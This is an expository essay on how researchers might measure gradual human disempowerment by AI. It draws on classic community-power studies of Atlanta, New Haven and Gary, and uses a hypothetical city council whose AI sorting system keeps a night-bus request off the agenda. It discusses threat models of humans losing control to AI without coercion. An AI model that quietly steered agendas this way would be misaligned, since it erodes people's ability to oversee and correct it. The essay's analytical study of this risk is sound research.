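# Measuring gradual human disempowerment when no one is overtly coerced

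## What does it mean to lose collective control without being forced?

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human participation in them. It involves no single seizure of power, and nobody has to intend it. Most earlier research on large-scale risks from AI concerned deliberate misuse or an abrupt takeover by systems that escape human control. People would presumably notice a takeover, but they might not object to a slow loss of influence in which they keep their votes, their offices and most of their habits. It is also not obvious what would count as evidence of such a loss. Political scientists faced a similar problem in the mid-twentieth century, when they argued over who really governed American cities.

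A hypothetical city council has nine members. Residents send requests through a website, an AI system sorts and ranks them, and the system drafts three options for a vote at each meeting. The councillors vote as they like. Nobody threatens or bribes them, and all nine say they are satisfied because meetings are shorter and potholes get filled sooner. But for four years the residents of one district have been asking for a night bus, and the system has filed their messages under complaints about existing routes. No option for a night bus has ever come to a vote, and the councillors have never heard of the idea.

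This hypothetical council has not necessarily lost anything. Before the system arrived, a human clerk read the letters and also left things out. Nine people cannot consider everything, so the fair comparison is with the clerk's selection, not with a council that read every letter. The case counts as a loss only if the night bus would have reached the council under the old arrangement or another the city could realistically have had, if it would have had some chance of passing, and if the councillors have no practical way to notice the gap and close it. If one of them can read the unsorted messages on Tuesday and put the bus on Thursday's agenda, the council has an imperfect assistant and little more to worry about. If the contract forbids inspection of the sorting, or nobody remembers how to prepare a meeting without the drafts, voting freely does not restore the control the council has lost.

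### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that such losses could add up across a whole society. It starts from the observation that economies and governments have, with terrible exceptions, served people tolerably well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions could not run without them. A state needed taxes on what people earned, officials to carry out its orders, and enough consent that it did not have to police everyone. Because people could withhold these things, even those without much formal power had some hold over those who had it. AI may remove the state's dependence on people. A government that draws its revenue from automated firms and runs its offices with software can ignore its citizens more easily,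 even if they all keep the right to vote.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people could lose collective control without any deception by AI systems. Firms and politicians who adopt AI early benefit, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company board may try to overrule its AI's advice and see the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy. Officials may find that they no longer understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change it. Problems in one domain can also spread to another, since powerful economic actors have long influenced governments. No one in this scenario makes an obviously foolish choice, and the early adopters would truthfully report that AI had made them more powerful.

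*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside government, in a future where AI matches people at most intellectual work. It suggests that once automated systems allocate resources at speed, institutions that see human deliberation as a bottleneck will cut it back. Nobody can test this claim directly, because these institutions do not exist yet. Researchers can observe a more modest version now, for instance by checking whether a council that adopts AI drafting spends less time on debate, and whether the time saved came from the arguments or the paperwork.

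How far past institutions behaved well because they needed people is open to dispute. Many democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do comparatively little paid work, which suggests that votes can influence governments even when the voters' labour isn't needed. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that votes have this influence only while officials, soldiers and taxpayers are willing to insist on the result. Both views are plausible, and the hypothesis depends a good deal on which is closer to the truth.

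Kulveit and colleagues call a societal system "aligned" to the extent that it serves human interests, but they also concede that we lack outside reference points for measuring this. A culture is hard to assess, for example, because the people judging how well it serves them learned their standards of judgment inside it. The metrics of human and AI influence that Kulveit and colleagues propose therefore cannot by themselves show whether a change in influence was for the worse.

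### Threats, agendas and wants

The hypothetical council stands to lose collective agency, the capacity of a group of people to decide together what happens to them and to change course later. Philosophers disagree about whether groups can be agents at all. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) identifies Christian List's account, which builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit, as the most systematic recent defence of the view that they can. For List, an agent has representations of how things are and of how it would like them to be, and can act on both. A council can meet that standard through its briefings, adopted plans and budget, even if all its information about the city comes from one AI system. It can therefore still be a group agent after losing collective agency in the sense used here, so the definition has to include the capacity to change course.

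*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Choosing and revising goals matters as much as reaching them. The paper adds that control always depends on who has it and at what level. The hypothetical council might lose control of the wording of street-cleaning contracts but keep control of the budget, or the reverse. The paper also argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it, since it would be enough for AI to disrupt their ability to get what they want.

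The vocabulary for how one party gets its way over another is older. *Power* (Lukes, 2005), first published in 1974 by the political theorist Steven Lukes, takes its definition of coercion from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. In their definition, two parties disagree about values or about what to do, and one secures the other's compliance by threatening to deprive them of something. Nobody has threatened the hypothetical councillors, so nobody has coerced them. Agenda control is power over which issues and options reach the people who decide. Preference shaping is influence on what people want or believe before they choose. Bachrach and Baratz also describe manipulation, in which people comply without recognising the source or the exact nature of the demand on them. They class it as a kind of force, by which they mean removing people's choice between complying and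 refusing. By that definition, a software vendor who secretly adjusted the sorting to push the night bus far down the list would have used force on the council, though not in the everyday sense of the word, which implies threats or violence.

Lukes distinguishes three dimensions of power by the kind of conflict an observer should expect to find. One-dimensional power means winning open decisions, where people state conflicting preferences and the researcher records who prevails. Two-dimensional power adds the ability to keep an issue from being decided. The conflict may then be covert, because the people shut out have grievances that never get a hearing, but a researcher can still find them by asking. Three-dimensional power shapes wants and beliefs so that no grievance arises. The conflict is then latent. The interests of the powerful differ from other people's real interests, which are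 roughly what those people would want if they could choose free of that power.

In the hypothetical city, a researcher who studied only the council's recorded votes would find nothing wrong. The night-bus messages express a covert grievance, which the researcher could find in the system's logs. If the city's chatbot had instead told residents for four years that night buses were wasteful, and they had stopped asking for them, the logs would contain no grievance either. Lukes objects to treating such an absence of grievance as proof of real consensus, because that rules out manipulated consensus "by definitional fiat". This objection is fair, but the absence doesn't prove manipulation either, since the residents may have heard a good argument about night buses and changed their minds.

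These ideas are also awkward to apply to AI because Lukes mostly writes about one party with interests exercising power over another. A sorting system may have no interests, and nobody may have meant it to hide anything. His framework can still cover this case, since he insists that an institution's bias can result from how the organisation works and persist even though no individual chose it. In the second edition he also withdraws his earlier definition of power as affecting others against their interests. He now treats power as a capacity, which those who have it may use to benefit others or never use. By that standard, the satisfaction of the nine hypothetical councillors is weak evidence about who controls their agenda, because they might be equally pleased with a system that has served them well so far but that they could not overrule.

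### Delegation, lost skills and rule by a few

People often delegate decisions to doctors, accountants and committees, and usually benefit. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), delegation alone is not disempowerment if people retain effective decision rights, alternatives they can switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The paper describes permanent disempowerment as a sequence that runs from a transfer of authority, through an erosion of meaningful agency, to the loss of any realistic way to restore it, and calls for separate evidence of each step. The hypothetical council's contract with its software vendor is so far evidence only of the first step. A permanent transfer would not necessarily be a disaster. 80,000 Hours accepts that people might one day knowingly choose to hand control to AI systems they consider worthy successors;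 the worry is about a handover that nobody intended and few would endorse.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, counts a lost skill as disempowerment only if people needed it to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values, or to act on those values. People who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite positioning are therefore not disempowered. Nor is a hypothetical councillor who forgets how to format minutes, but one who can no longer tell that forty differently worded letters describe the same problem has lost a skill needed to see the situation accurately. This test concerns individuals, however, and a skill that is useless to nearly everyone can still be valuable to a group as a fallback, which is why a navy that fears jammed satellites has reason to keep a few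 people who can use a sextant.

The remaining case is rule by a human elite that uses AI. Suppose the mayor's office has told the vendor to bury requests from a district that votes against the mayor. Residents have lost influence, but other humans have gained it, and the familiar remedy is to expose those people and remove them. To the district, elite rule and gradual disempowerment look identical, because in both there is no night bus and no vote on one. They differ in whether anybody can still change how the sorting works, and that difference may take years to show. If early adopters gain power first, as 80,000 Hours expects, a city on its way to gradual disempowerment would pass through a stage that looks like elite rule.

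### When individuals gain and the group loses

A person can become more capable through AI while a group that includes them becomes less so. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built simple simulated grid worlds in which an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. An assistant that did its job well could leave the bystander less able to affect what happened. This occurred in between 27% and 96% of the generated environments, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and capability. That wide range suggests that the harm depends on design choices as well as on the setting, which is perhaps the most useful part of the result. Grid worlds cannot show how common this harm is among citizens.

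In the civic equivalent, every resident of the hypothetical city gets an assistant that writes excellent letters. Each resident can now make a better case than before, but the council receives ten times as many letters and relies more than ever on the system that sorts them. Sharma and colleagues describe a related problem with a single letter. Someone who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the draft misstates their position. That person can write again, but if thousands of such comments are skewed in the same direction, the officials who read them will be responding to views the public does not hold.

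*Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of email filtering, which removed most spam from people's inboxes but also settled a political question by technical means. Users got a better product and less ability to affect the process or any later change to it. Most people would probably accept that trade, but a survey of satisfied users would record only the benefit. Conversely, a rule that barred the hypothetical councillors from taking private AI briefings would restrict each of them but might leave the council better able to reach its own judgment.

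### Would people let it happen?

Some critics doubt that a society would lose control this quietly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, are technologically deterministic because they model feedback that reinforces the risks but omit feedback that would slow them, leaving people as onlookers. Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects political systems to diverge, with the European Union, the United States and China absorbing AI at different speeds and under different rules. The "social singularity" of the title is a social rupture that the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke before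 the technology arrives.

The criticism counts strongly against any forecast of a smooth, uniform decline, but less against the claim that the danger exists. Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt and assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain it. Jedlička also grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest broke out, so a decade without unrest would fit either view. Jedlička leaves it to future research to turn these social mechanisms into something researchers can apply systematically.

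Researchers could narrow the disagreement by measuring what objections achieve as well as how many people object. If Jedlička is right, opposition should keep changing how institutions use AI, through cancelled contracts, new rules and successful strikes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the same amount of opposition should achieve less as institutions come to need people less. Researchers could test this by comparing cities and countries that adopt AI at different speeds. The historical cases are a limited guide here, because the weavers could see the looms and knew what had happened to their wages. Jedlička relies in part on reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that one perceives to be under threat, but in the hypothetical city the people who wanted a night bus don't know that a sorting system stands between them and the council. The resistance Jedlička describes is least likely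 where the loss concerns what reaches the agenda or what people come to want, so researchers could learn very little about either from a low number of protests.

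## How have researchers identified who holds power in a city?

In the 1950s, American social scientists tried to find out who really ran cities where elections were free and the richest people seldom held office. Some asked well-informed residents who had power, while others followed particular decisions to see who got their way. The two groups reached different conclusions and argued about them for decades. Their debate is useful here because each side was good at finding what the other's method could not detect.

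### Asking who matters in Atlanta

Floyd Hunter ran a neighbourhood club for poor boys in Atlanta until 1948, when his employers dismissed him for allowing an anti-segregation speech in the building. He returned as a graduate student in sociology to learn where the city's policies came from, and published the results in 1953. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, an open partisan of Hunter's, describes the study in detail in *Atlanta*.

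Hunter started with lists of prominent people. The Chamber of Commerce supplied business leaders, the League of Women Voters supplied government officials, and other local sources supplied civic leaders and "society" figures, 175 names in all. He asked 14 judges, mostly professionals who knew the city well, to pick the top leaders from these lists, and kept the 40 people with the most votes. He managed to interview 27 of them, and asked who the most important leaders were, how well they knew one another, and what the city's two main issues were. They could also name people he had missed, and he added the five whom at least four of them named.

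Most of Hunter's interviewees thought that a few people ran Atlanta, chiefly the owners, executives and lawyers of its largest businesses. These men lived in the same neighbourhood, joined the same clubs and sat on each other's boards. Hunter concluded that a new policy usually began as talk among friends over lunch. The friends tried the idea on other business circles, took it to one of two private discussion groups, and dropped it if they expected too much resistance. The public heard about it only when the Chamber of Commerce or a civic body proposed it, after the main choices had been made in private.

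The answers Hunter got depended a good deal on how he worded the question. A majority named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the city's most important leader, but 21 of the 27 would have put the chairman of the power company in charge of a new policy committee. The Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs and left most local matters to others. The answers also depended on whom Hunter asked. Of 26 leaders who named the main issues, 23 mentioned a business association's plan for the city's growth. Hunter also interviewed 34 leaders from the black community, who thought the main issues were better schools and housing.

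Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, objected that Hunter's central question was too vague. Hunter had asked interviewees to choose ten people from the list of 40 to decide on a project that needed leaders nearly everyone would accept. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl pointed out that they might have named different people for local taxes, schools and attracting a new industry. Hunter's results could therefore mean either that one small group had power over every issue or that different people had power over different issues. Domhoff replies that Hunter never claimed there was a single hierarchy, and instead described overlapping business "crowds" that took the lead on different issues.

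Dahl's second complaint was that Hunter had not seriously tested his hypothesis on a range of specific cases. *Power Structure Research*, on Domhoff's website Who Rules America?, quotes a 1958 article in which Dahl called this "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact". A reputation for power might come from newspaper publicity or from one past success. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, cites an example from Seattle, where another researcher used Hunter's method and identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. The most important local issue during that research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have restricted compulsory union membership. Most of the reputed leaders favoured the law but were afraid to say so in public, and it failed.

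Later research in Atlanta gave Hunter more support, because tracing decisions there gave roughly the same answer as asking people who held power. Kent Jennings, a political scientist from Dahl's side of the dispute, studied the city again in 1964, and his list of reputed leaders included 23 of Hunter's top 27. That overlap shows only that reputations were stable, but Jennings also found that most of the reputed leaders had influenced at least one of the actual issues he examined. Clarence Stone then traced urban renewal decisions in Atlanta from 1950 to 1970. He found that downtown business interests got land for a stadium and a civic centre, while the city built only a few thousand of the 17,000 homes it had promised after protests in black neighbourhoods.

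### Following decisions in New Haven

In *Who Governs?*, Dahl (1961) studied New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people, to ask who governs when nearly every adult can vote but money, status and knowledge are very unequally distributed. He began by listing 231 social notables, drawn from families that had attended the city's debutante ball, and 238 economic notables, such as large property owners, heads of major companies and bank directors. Only 24 people were on both lists, which did not suggest a single upper class with both social standing and economic control.

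For the main part of the study, Dahl examined decisions in three areas: the parties' nominations for office, public education, and urban redevelopment (a federally funded programme to clear and rebuild parts of the city). In each area, he reconstructed what had happened and recorded who had successfully proposed a policy or vetoed someone else's. He counted these people as having direct influence. The education cases were eight decisions made between 1953 and 1959, on matters including eye tests, teachers' promotions and money for school libraries.

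Only a few people had much direct influence in each of the three areas, but they were mostly different people from one area to the next, and few were notables. Party leaders settled the nominations. The mayor, Richard Lee, and his appointees dominated the school decisions, in which no economic notable played a part. Notables were much more common in redevelopment than chance would predict, but many of them sat on a citizens' commission that, in Dahl's judgment, mostly approved what the mayor wanted. Dahl concluded that New Haven had "dispersed inequalities", meaning that people who lacked one political resource, such as wealth, might have another, such as popularity with voters. He did not think the people ruled in any strict sense.

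Dahl also considered whether the economic notables might rule in secret. He rejected the idea partly because none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed hinted at it and several years of research turned up no clues. This is a reasonable argument against a conspiracy, but a weaker one against influence that everyone involved takes for granted, since people do not usually report what they regard as normal.

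The record of who proposed and who vetoed policies is also less objective than it looks. *Power in New Haven* (1972), a critical reassessment of the study, notes that Dahl never said what counted as a veto. It also cites Sidney Silverman, a British member of parliament whose bill to abolish hanging was heading for failure until the government rearranged parliamentary business to let it through. A tally of successful proposals would credit only Silverman, even though he could not have got the bill passed on his own.

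### What the archives added

Domhoff re-examined New Haven in the 1970s, using records that Dahl had not used and transcripts of Dahl's interviews, which Dahl gave him. Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* starts with the 24 names. A debutante ball is a narrow measure of social standing, and Dahl's economic list included car dealers and directors of very small banks. Domhoff instead defined the upper class by membership of three private clubs and the business community by shared directorships among large firms. Of the 319 local directors and law partners in his network, 56% belonged to at least one of the clubs, as did 24 of the 25 board members of the largest bank. The same city could seem to have two separate elites or one fairly unified elite, depending on how the lists were drawn up.

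Domhoff's evidence on redevelopment is more damaging to Dahl's account. Dahl wrote that Mayor Lee had to "wheedle, cajole, recruit" to win over reluctant business leaders. But the Chamber of Commerce's minutes show that a week after Lee's election in November 1953, its officers decided to ask him for a meeting, explain the whole programme and urge him to start it. Lee told them over lunch that he entirely agreed. In a supplement, also titled *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven*, Domhoff traces the plans back to 1941, when a city commission chaired by a telephone company executive hired a planner to redesign the city.

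Dahl's own interviews also suggest that a bank helped shape the city's plans. *Who Governs?* tells how Edward Logue, the city's development administrator, sat down late one night and drew the boundaries of a bold downtown project on a map. But Logue had told Dahl that at an earlier meeting, bankers at the largest bank said they were interested only if the city did the project "right". According to one of his lawyers, the city's first plan had been rather modest and the bank wanted something much bigger. The bank had therefore told Logue roughly what it would support before he drew the boundaries.

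Domhoff concludes that the bank and Yale ruled New Haven while Lee and Logue governed it. That goes further than the evidence, and he admits that the minutes do not prove that the chamber caused the programme. He also looked hard for signs that senior Yale officials cared about the plans of the early 1940s and found none. Wolfinger, who had watched Lee at work in city hall, reports that by 1966 New Haven had received about $790 per resident in federal renewal grants, against an average of about $54 across all cities. Ordinary business pressure does not easily explain this difference, because many cities had eager bankers. Domhoff attributes it to Prescott Bush, a senator and Yale trustee who sat on the committee that oversaw the programme. Wolfinger credits the mayor, and both could be right.

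Dahl interviewed people in 1957 and 1958 about events several years earlier, and his main informants were ambitious politicians and officials who had good reason to stress their own part. Domhoff's best argument is that tracing decisions rarely works until enough time has passed for internal documents to become available. An institution that uses AI may be able to keep such documents from the start, but this helps only if researchers can see them.

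### Power as a difference in probability

Neither city study measured how much power anyone had. Dahl had proposed a way to do so in 1957. His starting point was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Let p₁ be the probability that B does x if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does x if A does not act. The amount of A's power is then:

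M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so M, the change in probability, is 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1%, M is zero and the request gives Dahl no power over him. M can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably leads his son to go swimming instead. Dahl also required that the first person's action come before the second person's response and that there be some connection between them.

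Dahl had only human beings in mind, but the formula does not require A to intend anything, so it can be applied to software. Suppose that the hypothetical council's AI system now marks some of its drafted options as recommended. The council passes 80% of the recommended options and 50% of the others:

M = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30

To measure how much a recommendation raises an option's chance of passing, p₂ should be the chance that the same option would pass without one, but the 50% comes from different options. If the system tends to recommend what the council would accept anyway, the difference can be 30 percentage points even though the recommendations change nothing.

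Suppose the council has voted on 200 options, some routine and the others contested. It passes 90% of the routine options and 40% of the contested ones, whether or not the system recommends them. The system has learned to tell the two types apart and mostly recommends routine options.

| Hypothetical options | Recommended | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Routine (90% pass either way) | 72 of 80 pass | 18 of 20 pass |
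| Contested (40% pass either way) | 8 of 20 pass | 32 of 80 pass |
| All | 80 of 100 pass | 50 of 100 pass |

The bottom row gives the same 0.30 as before, but within each row above it the recommendation makes no difference. The system predicts the council's votes well but does not influence them.

Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they inferred from the vote which side the senator had worked for. Dahl saw that this method would give the highest rank to a "chameleon", a senator who took no position, guessed how the majority would vote and joined it. Such a senator would appear to win every time, although in fact the Senate had power over him.

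The simple comparison can also understate the system's effect. For example, the hypothetical system might recommend only contested options and raise their chance of passing from 40% to 70%, while routine options pass 90% of the time without its help. The simple comparison would then give −0.20, although the true effect would be +0.30. A city could get a better estimate by taking options that the system favours and hiding the recommendation on a random half of them. That would measure the effect of the recommendation, but not the effect of having the same system write all the options.

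Even a correct M applies only to one kind of decision. Dahl can make ten students attend a Friday examination, and the New Haven police can stop about half of drivers from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl asks whether he has more power over the students than the police have over the drivers, and he thinks the question has no answer unless we are willing to treat students and drivers as comparable. For the same reason, an average over all the hypothetical council's votes could hide a large effect on the budget among hundreds of votes on street signs.

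### Anticipated reactions

The chameleon illustrates what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions, by which people adjust their conduct in advance to what they expect someone else to accept or punish. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, give the example of a president who sends Congress only bills that most of its members will like. Congress passes them all, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress. If anything, Congress has shaped the president's programme without rejecting a single bill.

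Dahl used the same idea to explain how ordinary citizens mattered in New Haven. Most of them never proposed or vetoed anything, but elected leaders considered voters' real or imagined preferences when choosing policies. Dahl called this indirect influence. It is hard to measure because, as he acknowledged, leaders also shape the preferences they respond to. Wolfinger had some direct evidence that leaders paid attention to voters, since he had observed Lee's constant concern with the next election.

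Like Bachrach and Baratz's president, an AI system trained on the hypothetical council's past votes gets its drafts passed because it has adapted to the council. This seems good for the councillors, but after an election the system could go on offering new members the kind of options their predecessors liked. A high approval rate could therefore mean that the present council is in control, that the previous one still is, or that a new council simply accepts what it is given.

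People can also anticipate the AI. Suppose the hypothetical city's transport department comes to believe that the system ranks proposals with uncertain costs near the bottom, and stops submitting them. The system has changed what the department asks for, but its records don't show this influence because it now rejects almost nothing. The department may even be wrong about the ranking. Bachrach and Baratz mention a "rule of misanticipated reactions", under which someone grudgingly conforms to a wish that the other party turns out not to have had. Similarly, staff who only half understand an AI system could easily give up good proposals because of a ranking rule it doesn't use.

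### Putting an AI system on the list

Hunter's method needs little change to cover AI. A researcher in the hypothetical city would list every party that might settle a matter: councillors, the mayor's aides, department heads, the software vendor, business groups, residents' associations and the AI system. Officials would then say whose view had usually settled matters and whose objection would have been enough to block a decision. To meet Dahl's criticism, the researcher should ask separately about areas such as budgets, transport and housing, and let respondents add names to the list. It would also be worth asking clerks and residents' groups the same questions, since Atlanta's business leaders and black leaders saw their city so differently.

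One round of answers would be hard to interpret. A system that the mayor had publicized heavily might get more nominations than it deserved, or it might get too few because councillors were embarrassed to admit that they usually follow it. Changes in the answers over several years would be more informative. If the system's name gradually replaced those of department heads, this would at least show that officials believed influence had moved. Jennings's results are encouraging because they suggest that reputations do not shift much merely because a different researcher is asking.

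The survey would miss influence that officials cannot see. The hypothetical councillors have never heard of the night bus, so they have no reason to name the sorting system that kept it from them. They might instead name the aide who presents the options each week. Even if they correctly named "the AI", that could mean the model, the vendor who configured it or the employee who wrote its instructions, and anyone trying to change the outcome would need to know which.

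Using Dahl's method, a researcher would choose a set of decisions and follow each one from first draft to vote, recording who first proposed the idea, who changed it and how, who blocked alternatives, and whose version passed. To show why the order of events matters, Dahl imagines a company whose president announces every new policy and gets instant compliance, until an investigation finds that the head of sales suggested each policy to him beforehand. Timestamped draft histories could reveal the same pattern in the hypothetical city if a councillor's proposals regularly repeated the previous week's AI briefing. Dahl doubted that many institutions would have such records of what happened before a vote, but software may have made this part of the researcher's work easier.

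A proposal may originate before the first draft. If the hypothetical system proposes a new car park, the idea may come from a consultant's report that somebody uploaded years ago, much as Logue's map followed plans and conditions that others had set. The researcher therefore needs the system's instructions and source documents as well as its drafts. The researcher should still interview people, because the log does not record what a councillor and a developer agree on over lunch. A recorded approval also does not show how carefully anyone read the draft.

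Tracing also depends on which decisions the researcher picks. Domhoff complained that Dahl chose visible issues without asking local people what mattered to them, and that New Haven's business leaders had little reason to care about most of the school decisions he studied. In the hypothetical city, residents and junior staff could help choose the cases, but only from matters that had come to a decision, and the night bus has not come to one in four years. Bachrach and Baratz called such exclusions nondecisions, and researchers would not reliably find them using either Hunter's questions or Dahl's case histories.

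## How can an issue that never reaches a decision be studied?

Bachrach and Baratz argued in two articles, published in 1962 and 1963, that most students of city politics had looked for power only where people were making decisions. In their view, power has a second face, which limits decisions to "safe" issues. A council can debate bus shelters freely, with different sides winning each month, as a pluralist would hope, while rents never come up.

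Bachrach and Baratz say that nondecision-making occurs when a community's dominant values, its accepted rules, the power relations among its groups or its instruments of force prevent a grievance from developing into an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from deciding to do nothing, because a council that votes to leave its bus service unchanged has still considered the issue. Bachrach and Baratz borrow the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who held that every organisation favours some kinds of conflict and suppresses others.

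Their example comes from "Springdale", a small town that Joseph Vidich and Arthur Bensman described in a 1958 book. The school administrators there had serious grievances. They kept their complaints to themselves because they expected to get nowhere in a town that was dominated by rural values, had few professionals among its leaders, and traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote. Wolfinger points to another part of the same book, where a community club gathered support for specific measures and the village board gave way because it feared that the club's supporters would otherwise run candidates against it. The administrators' silence therefore shows that they expected to lose, but not that they would have lost.

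A nondecision is something that did not happen, so Bachrach and Baratz knew critics would call it unobservable. They answered that a researcher can observe the grievance and the values and rules that hold it back. In the hypothetical city, a researcher could find the night-bus messages and their wrong category in the logs, but that would not establish that the misfiling kept the bus off the agenda.

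### The Baltimore study

In *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz applied their ideas to poverty and race in Baltimore. They described how the mayor and business leaders deflected black residents' demands through appointments, task forces and some welfare measures, and how black residents eventually gained access to city politics through open struggle, including riots. Lukes thought the second face of power a considerable advance but found the study "very thin and inadequate". By then Bachrach and Baratz defined a nondecision as a kind of decision, so they looked for individual acts of deflection. They said little about how the inactivity of leaders and the sheer weight of institutions had for years discouraged black residents from even trying to enter the city's politics.

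Wolfinger was harsher about the new definition. It covered any decision that thwarted a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, so politicians seemed to make a nondecision every time they won. Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They also counted a business association's support for racial integration, because they thought it helped keep moderate and militant black residents divided. If conservative and liberal appointments are both evidence of suppression, it is hard to imagine an appointment that would not be. Bachrach and Baratz had surveyed Baltimore's residents but hardly used the answers, and they presented no data on who benefited from the city's policies, although they had criticised other researchers for neglecting that question.

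### Dirty air in two steel towns

The political scientist Matthew Crenson found a better subject in air pollution, which instruments can measure whether or not anybody complains. In his book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes at length, Crenson asks why many American cities with dirty air failed to make a political issue of it. He first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social characteristics of the population could fully explain why some cities took up the issue earlier or more effectively than others.

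He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana, East Chicago and Gary, which were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago took action to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. When East Chicago passed its ordinance, it had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party organisation and was dominated by one company, US Steel, which had built the city and was responsible for its prosperity.

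Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power kept the issue from coming up for many years. People in Gary anticipated the company's reaction, so it did not have to react. When campaigners tried to raise the issue, the company frustrated them by refusing to take a position. One campaigner recalled that executives would nod sympathetically, agree that air pollution was terrible, and then do nothing either way. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to step in, and even then, according to Crenson, the company influenced the content of the ordinance without acting on it. A researcher who recorded who proposed and who vetoed measures in Gary would have found little evidence of US Steel's influence.

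The comparison with East Chicago supplies what Lukes calls the relevant counterfactual, which is what people would have done, thought or wanted without the alleged power. Dahl's p₂ is a counterfactual of this kind. Nobody could observe it in Gary, because nobody could repeat the 1950s there without US Steel, so East Chicago serves as a substitute. If people with similar jobs and similar air demanded and got an ordinance in a city that no single company dominated, it is more likely that people in Gary would have done the same without US Steel's dominance.

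One pair of cities is still weak evidence. If US Steel's dominance made no difference and both cities were equally likely to act first, there was still a 50% chance that East Chicago would do so. The two cities also had different party organisations, so it is impossible to tell from this pair alone whether the company or the party caused the delay.

### The test on 51 cities

Crenson tested the hypotheses from the two histories using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry stayed silent about it. He explained this pattern by arguing that clean air benefits everyone a little while its costs fall heavily on a few firms, so those firms have more reason to resist than anyone else has to campaign.

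Strong parties also generally held the issue back, because clean air did not provide the specific benefits that American party machines offered. But in cities where industry was reputed to be very powerful, a strong party improved the issue's chances. Crenson thought that the party in these cities would try to use the issue to gain industry's influence. This result does not fit easily with the history of Gary, which had both a powerful company and a strong party but did not pass its ordinance until 1962. If the pattern from the 51 cities held in Gary, the party should have sped up the ordinance, which makes US Steel the more likely cause of the delay.

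Crenson also found that issues could crowd each other out. Where local leaders were concerned about business and industrial development, they tended to ignore dirty air. This directly challenged the pluralists, who had treated issues as rising and falling more or less independently. It also suggests how the hypothetical council could lose sight of the night bus without anyone rejecting it, since a system that is very good at finding potholes could fill the agenda of every meeting with them.

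### Who chooses the non-events?

Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, had stated the main objection in 1963, in a passage that Lukes quotes at length. For every event that occurs, an infinite number of others do not. The hypothetical council did not approve a night bus this year, but it did not approve a monorail or a zoo either. Someone has to decide which of these non-events matter, and a researcher who is free to choose will probably find the kind of power he already believed in. Polsby thought it plainly inappropriate for an outside observer to pick outcomes that the residents themselves did not consider important.

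Polsby did accept one way of choosing, which was to look for outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get. But he argued that if they had pursued those outcomes openly, the method Dahl used in New Haven had a reasonable chance of finding them. This is a problem for anyone studying nondecisions, because an issue with active supporters seems to require no new method, and the researcher may have invented an issue that has none.

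This dilemma does not arise for the Springdale administrators, because they had a grievance and chose not to pursue it. It does not arise for the hypothetical residents either, because they have openly asked for a night bus and Dahl's method would still miss the request. Polsby's rule is good for selecting issues, provided the researcher starts from what people have asked for or complained about, including in private.

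To study nondecisions, researchers would need to know what people wanted, what they believed about their chances of getting it and why they kept quiet. Wolfinger doubted that researchers could get this data. Bachrach and Baratz had themselves warned that direct questions would be of little use, because people might be unaware of a nondecision, want to conceal it or be preoccupied with their defeat. These problems make it hard to detect a loss of influence by surveying the people who have lost it.

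Even good data might not settle the matter. Suppose a researcher's theory of how people would behave if left to themselves predicts that poor residents will demand higher taxes on the rich, but they don't. Wolfinger pointed out that somebody may have exercised power over them, or the theory may be wrong, and their silence fits both explanations equally well. He also cited the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that staying out of collective action can be rational. A steelworker in Gary who campaigned for clean air would have given up his own evenings, while everybody else would have shared any improvement in the air. People can know that something harms them and be free to object, yet still reasonably leave it to others.

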